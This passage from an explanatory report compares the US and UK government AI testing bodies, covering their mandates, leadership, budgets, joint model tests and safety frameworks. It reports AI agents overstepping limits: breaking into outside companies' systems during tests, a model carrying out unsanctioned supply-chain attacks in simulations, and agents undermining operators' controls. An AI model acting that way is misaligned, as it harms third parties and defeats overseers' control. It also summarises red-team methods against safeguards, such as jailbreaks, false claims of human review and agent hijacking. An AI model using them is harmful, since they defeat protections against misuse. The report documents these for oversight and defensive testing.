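| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Kept within criminal misuse, with a new team | No stated task |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped as a focus | No stated task; NIST's separate consortium has a group on bias |
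| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept in research | Only as foreign influence through rivals' systems |
| Loss of control | Kept | No stated task, but guidance on uncontrolled agents in October 2026 |
| Labelling AI-generated content | No stated task | Dropped from the center's list of duties |
| Rival countries' AI systems | Tests some Chinese models; no separate duty | Added |
| International competition | No stated task | Added |
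| Opposing foreign regulation | No stated task | Added |

The UK institute's mandate narrowed in a limited sense. The institute gave up one politically contentious subject and put more effort into crime, but kept studying loss of control. The US center gave up more, but it also took on trade, diplomacy and the assessment of foreign technology, so its list of duties is arguably longer than before. The US government shifted its center's focus from the risks AI poses to the public to the security and commercial success of American AI, so "redirected" is more accurate than "narrowed" for the US center.

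Events have since led the center to return partly to its earlier focus. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, which showed that loss of control was a real risk. That October, the center published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as dealing with agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. Under the practices, a developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it has contained the agent before work resumes, and notify the government.

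NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and announced six task groups, as reported in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One covered chemical and biological security, and another covered the bias and limitations of generative tools. By October there was a Task Group 8, on monitoring and containing agents, which commented on the new practices.

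### Industry's main contact and the AI Action Plan

The center is industry's main contact, so developers don't have to negotiate separately with several departments and intelligence agencies. This role gives it no power to demand anything, but the officials who arrange the tests can influence which agencies take part and what they look for.

The center's authority within the government is limited, however. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page on the center's duties, directs it to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its agreements with developers also support classified testing, but its listed duties include coordinating with defense and intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations, not leading the classified work. If a classified test produced the most alarming result,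 the finding might be another agency's.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 expanded the center's responsibilities. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan makes the center part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and puts it in charge of assessing models for national-security risks. Under the plan, regulators should also explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That could give the center's findings indirect legal weight, for example if a financial regulator relied on the center's methods when deciding whether a bank's AI system was safe enough.

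The plan also instructs NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards and procedures for responding to incidents (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). This work led to the October 2026 practices.

The center also has a role in government purchasing. NIST's 2026 announcements include a memorandum under which the center will support the evaluation of AI during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. If federal buyers came to rely on the center's results, a developer could lose sales over a poor one, which would make it harder to dismiss than a poor result on a voluntary test. The center would then have influence in the American market that the UK institute lacks. However, the memorandum commits the center only to supporting evaluations and does not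 make a good result a condition of sale.

IFP, a Washington think tank, sorted the tasks in the plan and Lutnick's announcement into four streams of work and estimated the cost of each. The first is to bring frontier AI experts into government, so that officials can make informed decisions about a technology that changes faster than government usually does. IFP argued that recognizing the need for such a center was not enough to equip it for the job. The center's staffing and funding since then support that argument.

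### The third American name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. A week before signing it, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

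The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so a simple program that sorts job applications could qualify. In technical writing, the term usually means a system far more capable than any human. The order does not require agencies to rewrite existing contracts or regulations, so the testing agreements remain unchanged.

The order does not mention the testing center, but NIST evidently renamed it to comply. The change came within two weeks of the order, because on 12 October the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported on plans for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST also put innovation ahead of standards in the new name, which replacing "AI" with "SI" did not require.

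The center's duties did not change with its name. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* preserves the opening sentence of the mandate under the center's second name, CAISI, which made it industry's main contact for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's current version changes only that phrase, to "commercial SI systems". The focus on demonstrable risks and the duty to resist foreign regulation also come from Lutnick's 2025 announcement. Elsewhere in government, the Marine Corps told its personnel that the order left rules on security, privacy and purchasing unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

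The definition of super intelligence could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal one that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. The center's third name is so far only a change of wording, but its field might narrow if Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most powerful models.

### Three heads in four months

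The center's leadership changed more in 2026 than its duties did. In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out of the job four days later. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March.

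Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced Burns the same month. He was director when the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Mullick (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, that Fall had resigned after about three months in the job. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

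Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. He also runs the center's parent body, so he splits his time between the two. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) report that the center still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left.

Such turnover weakens a body whose influence depends on voluntary cooperation. A company that hands over a model without safeguards, and details of how it works, needs to trust the people who receive it. It also wants to know that the director who promises to keep a result confidential will still be there when the test ends. Burns's removal may discourage other candidates, because the people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute advertises on its recruitment page that its staff include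 senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What each government spends

The AP report put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. That would put the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million. The AP did not attribute either figure to a budget document, and the institute's recruitment page mentions only "substantial funding". The comparison is probably good enough to show a large gap, but not its exact size.

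*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an April 2026 article on a website about grants, gives a much higher figure for the American center, $55 million in the spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year, along with 17 tasks from the administration. If both figures come from real budget lines, the simplest explanation is that $55 million covers AI work across NIST and $10 million is the center's share. The appropriations documents would settle this. Without them, the AP figure is better supported, because it comes from a news agency reporting on the center itself and fits the AP's description of the center as tiny.

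As a rough estimate, if one specialist costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 50 and leaves nothing for computing. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who at the same rate would cost a little over $20 million, leaving nearly $60 million for computing, research grants and other expenses. Real salaries will differ, especially in Britain, where the civil service pays less than American technology companies. The money left for computing matters because testing AI agents takes a lot of computing time, and a team that can afford more and longer attempts is more likely to discover what a model can do.

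An institute's authority depends on more than its budget. The US center can borrow experts from agencies with far larger budgets and use classified knowledge that those agencies have paid for. A developer may also care more about a thin report from its home government than a thorough one from abroad. Still, a developer that only wanted the better measurement would often have reason to turn to the UK institute.

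By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI appears to have thought the center's resources were inadequate. It was probably also acting partly in its own interest, since it may prefer a capable voluntary body to a regulator with legal powers.

### The halt in American publication

The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. The AP's report did not include an answer from the center.

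Taken literally, the first statement is too broad, because the center developed the practices on AI incidents published in October. The stoppage concerns assessments of particular models, which are what matter for deciding whose findings count. As of 24 November 2026, the most recent assessment on NIST's page for the center was still that of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

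Earlier in the year the center had published more. NIST's list of AI news includes an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a joint project with the UK institute. The center left the UK institute out of its May announcement of agreements, but the joint project indicates that the two teams were evidently still working together in 2026, regardless of relations between their governments.

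Both assessments covered Chinese models that anyone could download. They fit the center's duty to examine rivals' technology, and the center could publish them without an American developer's consent. Most of what the center knows about unreleased American models has probably never been public, so the halt removed the visible part of its work and left outsiders with almost no way to judge the rest.

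Fall resigned a month before Congress asked its questions, so the lack of a director may explain the center's silence. Someone has to approve a report that could embarrass a company or a government, and an acting head with another job may prefer to wait. Alternatively, superiors at the Commerce Department or the White House might have ordered the silence. In either case, the center may still be passing its findings to developers privately.

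The UK's AI Security Institute continued to publish. One of the studies it features on its homepage compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading closed models. By the autumn of 2026, the institute had a clear lead over its US counterpart in publishing, which is one sign of authority.

### A reporting line to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported, according to CNA, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The report did not name the officials, who would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost his job. A White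 House official said problems coordinating with the department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

On 8 November, the AP described a similar but less formal arrangement. Two former officials told the AP that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither cites a published order transferring authority. The center is still legally part of NIST, but in practice its officials may have been answering to a second set of superiors as well.

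Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize judgements on matters as serious as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for putting nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that by giving leading roles to the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief, the administration was shifting towards treating model safety as a security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

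None of these critics cited a case of the White House changing a finding. Their argument rests on incentives. Without falsifying any numbers, officials can influence results by choosing which models the center examines, how long the tests run and which reports it publishes. The center has already stopped publishing its assessments, so such influence would be very hard to detect.

Others told the AP that being closer to the president could raise the center's standing and perhaps its budget. This is plausible, because a $10 million office several layers down in the Commerce Department is unlikely to be able to delay the release of a product worth billions. If its director had ready access to the president's advisers, companies would respond faster. The center might also avoid the confusion of different agencies sending the same developer different requests.

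Access to the White House could increase the center's influence but make its findings less reliable. If a developer then changed a model after hearing from the center, it might be responding to the evidence or to the center's White House connections. Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request that British testers wait for American officials to finish. If center staff now report to him, he also supervises some of the people who would do the testing.

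### Britain's institute and the ministry that courts AI companies

The UK institute also answers to politicians, because it is a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ministers lead. That department also tries to attract AI investment and bring AI into public services. The US center is in a similar position because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business.

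The conflict was visible when the British institute was renamed, because the government announced the institute's stronger focus on security together with the government's own new partnership with Anthropic. Kyle was responsible for both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind became partners later. If the institute found a serious danger in a model from any of these companies, it would be reporting on a partner of its own ministry, and ministers hoping for a new data centre might want the report delayed or softened.

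The case for this arrangement resembles the case for the American one. The department can offer companies things that a team of scientists cannot, such as government contracts and access to ministers, and the AI Security Institute may benefit from the goodwill. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access, for instance, came in a memorandum mostly about other subjects, and a separate testing body with nothing else to offer might not have obtained it. The department's funding also lets the institute hire from the companies it examines, and the institute says its unique structure within government lets it "operate like a startup".

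The British institute has two advantages over its US counterpart. It has no duty to protect its country's AI companies from foreign regulation, and it still publishes results that outsiders can check against other tests. Neither advantage legally protects it from a minister who dislikes a finding. Because it depends on the developers' consent, it has to worry about offending them as well as its own government.

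## What the institutes' tests found

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested two American models together before release and published the results. Since then each has mostly published alone. The UK institute has reported on leading American models, while the US center's public assessments have covered Chinese ones. The two early reports are unusually useful because they contain both bodies' results for the same models at the same time.

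### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Both institutes had tested it during a short period of access and given Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Their technical report that November covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

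Each institute ran its own tests on these subjects and published the results under its own name, but the UK institute withheld its biology findings, so only the American results in that field are public. The institutes also advised each other on methods and interpretation. NIST called the tests "separate but complementary" in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

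Both institutes tested cyberattack skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The model worked as an agent, using software that gave it a task and a list of tools, ran each command it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the output. This continued until the model found the string or ran out of steps. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and the institutes counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

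The US institute took 40 challenges from public competitions. The UK institute used 47, including 32 that experts had developed privately, and graded them by the skill they required. An "apprentice" challenge, for example, called for the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. Public challenges let other researchers repeat a test, but their solutions may be in a model's training data. Private ones reduce that risk, though outsiders have to trust the institute's description of them.

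In December the institutes did the same for o1, an OpenAI model, using the same sets of challenges. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not cover safeguards, and the UK institute again withheld its biology findings. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release.

The table shows the share of cyber challenges that each new model solved, next to the share solved by the best older model that the same institute tested for comparison.

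| Institute and challenges | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, public competitions | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% in the summary, 36% in the body | 46% |

The American and British results differed on how both models compared with older ones. On the American challenges, the upgraded Sonnet came slightly behind the best older model and o1 came well ahead. On the British challenges, Sonnet came out ahead and o1 fell behind at the non-expert level. A company could have cited the US results to call o1 more dangerous than its predecessors, or the UK results as reassurance.

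Neither institute presented this as a disagreement, and most of the gaps are too small to support one. At the apprentice level, Sonnet solved five of 14 challenges and the older model solved four. On the American set, Sonnet trailed by one challenge out of 40. The US result for o1 is more substantial, since o1 solved every challenge that any older model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The UK institute judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best older models in the areas of attack where it compared them most closely.

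Each institute also got different numbers for the same model a month apart. The US institute reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of its challenges in November and 35% in December. The UK institute's figure at the apprentice level rose from 36% to 46%. The institutes tested a pre-release version the first time and the public one the second time, and they may have adjusted their software in between. Ordinary variation in such tests is therefore enough to explain a difference of a few points between the two institutes.

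The two institutes' results for Sonnet agreed more closely on software development. The US institute asked it to improve nine machine-learning systems and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best older model, although the institute did not consider the difference statistically significant. On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, Sonnet succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the best older model.

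The US institute's biology test, which used multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, shows how much a tester's choices matter. Without external tools, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the institute gave it standard software for handling such sequences, it did slightly better than the experts, who had also had tools. Without this step, the institute would have reported that the model was below expert level on every set of questions except one about reading tables.

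Both institutes found that users could get round Sonnet's safeguards. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, and the model complied with most harmful requests in every category. The UK institute reused an attack it had developed against the previous version of Sonnet. On a public set of harmful requests, the attack worked 78% of the time with one attempt and 98% within five. The institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes added that other public models had the same weakness.

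The two institutes stated separate findings, and the UK institute stated its own conclusion on safeguards. They never combined their scores into one rating or said which should prevail. Both included the same disclaimer in their reports, warning readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

### Weaknesses found and repaired in 2025

In 2025 both institutes measured safeguards and also helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen theirs. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September.

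In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI credited the two institutes with different findings. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

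CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine the others separately.

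The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards for almost any prohibited request. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again, with meetings roughly every week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that detect harmful content. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account.

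Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and the institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers found that a false claim of human review could get a request past the filters, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a way to disguise harmful exchanges. Patching that one method would have left similar ones open, so Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such findings to "government red-teamers" without specifying which government employed them.

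Findings from both institutes have led to repairs, which are the best public evidence that developers take those findings seriously. In OpenAI's case, the UK institute's work covered biological misuse and CAISI's covered the security of an agent, so the two did not have to compete.

Fixing a security flaw improves a company's product, so a repair does not show that the company would accept a finding that cost it sales or delayed a release. CAISI also seems to have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the product's release. The companies wrote the detailed accounts themselves and had good reason to appear responsive, and OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of fix.

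The two bodies described the work slightly differently. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, which it said CAISI had done in partnership with the UK institute. That is generous to CAISI, since OpenAI credited the biosecurity reports to the UK institute. The UK institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* put more emphasis on the value of the partnership between the two countries. Neither body added technical findings of its own, and both directed readers to the companies' posts.

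### British tests of American models in 2026

By 2026 the UK institute considered capture-the-flag challenges too narrow to show whether a model could carry out a whole attack. It had built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

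Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its performance was still improving near that limit, so more tokens would probably have raised its score.

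AISI noted that the range had no human defenders and few of the security tools a company would normally have, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI did not say whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards for the test.

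On 30 April the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today, and averaged 71.4% success on the hardest set of separate challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It completed a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours in less than 11 minutes. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute inferred that recent gains in cyber ability were not confined to one company's models.

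Two weeks later the institute published results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's post, which reports that the checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 in the same comparison.

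The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more in about one comparison in four. The result on the second range, Cooling Tower, strengthens the case for a real improvement. This range simulates an industrial control system, and the earlier Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary computer network leading to it. The Decoder reported that the newer checkpoint solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts and that no model had solved it before.

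AISI has also tested what models do without instructions. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software or services the target depends on.

How far this result applies to users depends on which safeguards were active during the simulations. If the testers switched off OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse, the result reflects the model's own tendencies more than the behaviour of the finished product, which might have blocked some of the attacks.

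Agents that exceed their instructions are also a problem for the testers. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. On 1 October it described security changes to its testing and the work still to be done.

In December the institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses planted for the model to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, and its security controls are stronger. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Infosecurity Magazine's report of these results didn't give the number of runs, and runs that broke off early for technical reasons were presumably not counted.

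Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organizations on cyber defence, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. In April, the institute had tested a model that sometimes took over a weakly defended network, and in December it tested models that consistently took over a hardened one.

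### The American record, and whether the two bodies have disagreed

The US center has published much less. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST did not say how many led to a public report. The known reports are the two joint ones from 2024 and a few on Chinese models, so most of the evaluations evidently have none. This lack of reports on American models predates the halt in publication that Congress asked about in August.

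The center may have equally serious findings about Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. It could even have better ones, because it can use classified information in its tests. But outsiders can't compare them with the British results, and another government can't cite them when deciding how to protect its own networks.

The UK institute's published results also have gaps. In 2026, its most detailed public results on individual models were about cyberattacks, where it can describe a simulated network without helping anyone attack a real one. Detailed results on biological weapons are harder to publish safely. The institute withheld its biology findings from both joint reports without explaining why. The US institute published more on biology in 2024 than the UK institute did.

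The US and UK institutes have both assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which gives the best opportunity to compare their findings since the joint reports. The UK institute wanted to know how long defenders have after a new ability appears in a closed American model before it appears in one that criminals can download and run privately.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight models' delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 separate challenges and ten attempts at a cyber range called The Last Ones. On the separate challenges, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro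 was five months behind on the challenges and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the range.

The models' own safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a challenge, and the testers asked again. The institute thought it had probably underestimated both models slightly, because it made no special effort to adapt its software to them. It also considered the range results weaker evidence than the challenge results, because it has far fewer ranges than challenges.

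If the US center estimated a different number of months, it would not necessarily be disagreeing with the UK institute, whose own estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months depending on the type of test. The two would contradict each other only if they reached incompatible conclusions about the same ability in the same version, tested under similar conditions.

Neither institute has used the published findings described here to dispute a result of the other's. The results for o1 come closest to a disagreement, but they appeared side by side in a report that both institutes had approved, and differences in the challenges are enough to explain them. The lack of disputes is weak evidence that the institutes agree in general. They have seldom published on the same American model since 2024, so the public would probably not have learned of a disagreement.

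### How two sound tests can give different answers

Private testing companies provide a further check on the institutes, and one company's results show how much depends on the choice of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, as the UK institute did on Zero Energy. On Irregular's hard challenges, which involve finding flaws in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's top category, "Elite". On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's results show large gains and a clear limit, whereas someone who read only the UK result might think GPT-6 Astra had mastered cyberattacks. Both sets of results can be correct because the tests used different tasks.

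The institutes' results can also differ when the task is the same. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company from the first section, gives both institutes its new model, and both test it on the same simulated network. With the safeguards off and a short time limit, the model has a 10% chance of breaking in on each attempt. With the safeguards on, it refuses most of the time, and the chance falls to 3%. With the safeguards off and a longer time limit, the chance rises to 20%.

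The institutes also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the short test without safeguards, *p* is 0.1, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

| Version and time limit | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
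|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, short limit | 3% | 26% |
| Safeguards off, short limit | 10% | 65% |
| Safeguards off, long limit | 20% | 89% |

One institute could therefore report 3% and the other 89% without either being wrong. The 3% applies to an ordinary user who tries once with the public version, while the 89% applies to a patient attacker who has bypassed the safeguards and needs to succeed only once. If the test in Halden's safety framework were only whether the model "can" break into a company network, Halden could defend answering yes or no.

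Real tests are usually less sensitive to repetition than this, because models solve some tasks every time and others never. On the American challenges in 2024, o1 succeeded in about 35% of single attempts and solved 45% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. Repetition matters most for tasks that a model solves only occasionally. Those are often the tasks nearest the limit of its abilities, where a company is most likely to be deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

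Luck adds to the problem when there are only a few runs. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. Two institutes could run the same test on the same version, and one might report that the model could not break in while the other reported one or two successes. More runs would resolve the disagreement, but an attempt on a large range can use 100 million tokens, and the developer may plan to release the model the following week.

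### What a test under time pressure can show

A pre-release test gives stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model takes over a simulated network, the testers know it can do so, at least under the conditions they set. If it fails, the cause may be poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. Even ten failures in ten attempts are weak reassurance, since a model with a 26% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about one time in 20.

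The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. Both institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The UK institute added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. It also found faults in its own software during the Sonnet test, and the model's scores rose after the institute fixed them.

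The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover better techniques after the release, because users would have more time than the testers did, so they planned further tests then. A company that treats a pre-release score as the most a model can do is therefore misreading it.

Comparisons between models are somewhat safer than absolute scores. If a new model does much better than an old one with the same tools and time limit, the tester's general shortcomings probably don't explain the whole difference. But the set-up can still favour one model. The institutes had tuned their software to work well with the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned that this could produce arbitrary differences from other companies' models, particularly where the gaps were small.

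A short test is well suited to finding particular flaws in safeguards, because a single working attack proves that a flaw exists. Checking a repair takes longer, because the tester needs the final version and has to search for new attacks as well as repeat the old one. OpenAI concluded from its work in 2025 that ongoing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before release. Its weekly exchanges with the UK institute gave the testers several chances to attack each new set of defences.

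In 2026, the UK institute's testers needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version the institute received had a configuration problem, so the testers could not verify whether the final safeguards would have stopped the jailbreak.

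## Who decides that a danger threshold has been crossed

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 although the UK institute had been unable to confirm that the final safeguards would stop the jailbreak it had found. Nobody outside the company had to approve the release. OpenAI judged the risk under its own safety framework, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do under theirs, and explained its judgement in its own system card.

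A government finding can affect a release only if the framework gives it a formal role or the people who rule on the threshold choose to act on it.

### What the frameworks say about outsiders

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model has to meet that standard during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

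A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the release, running more tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The company also consults outside experts to inform this work and to build confidence that it is keeping its commitments. An institute's report can reach the advisory group as evidence, but the institute has no vote there.

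These rules may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, said the company intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed, but did not name any or specify what they would do.

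Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. The policy now centres on Risk Reports, the company's own assessments of the dangers its models pose. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on external review of those reports that covers the choice of reviewers, their access and the contents of the review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had the same headings. In April, between the two versions, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects part of the company's board, to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

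Reviewers the trust has approved may feel freer to criticize than a government tester who needs the company's goodwill to see the next model. But they examine a report Anthropic has written, and the research organization GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic can also change the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the February rewrite pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone if necessary.

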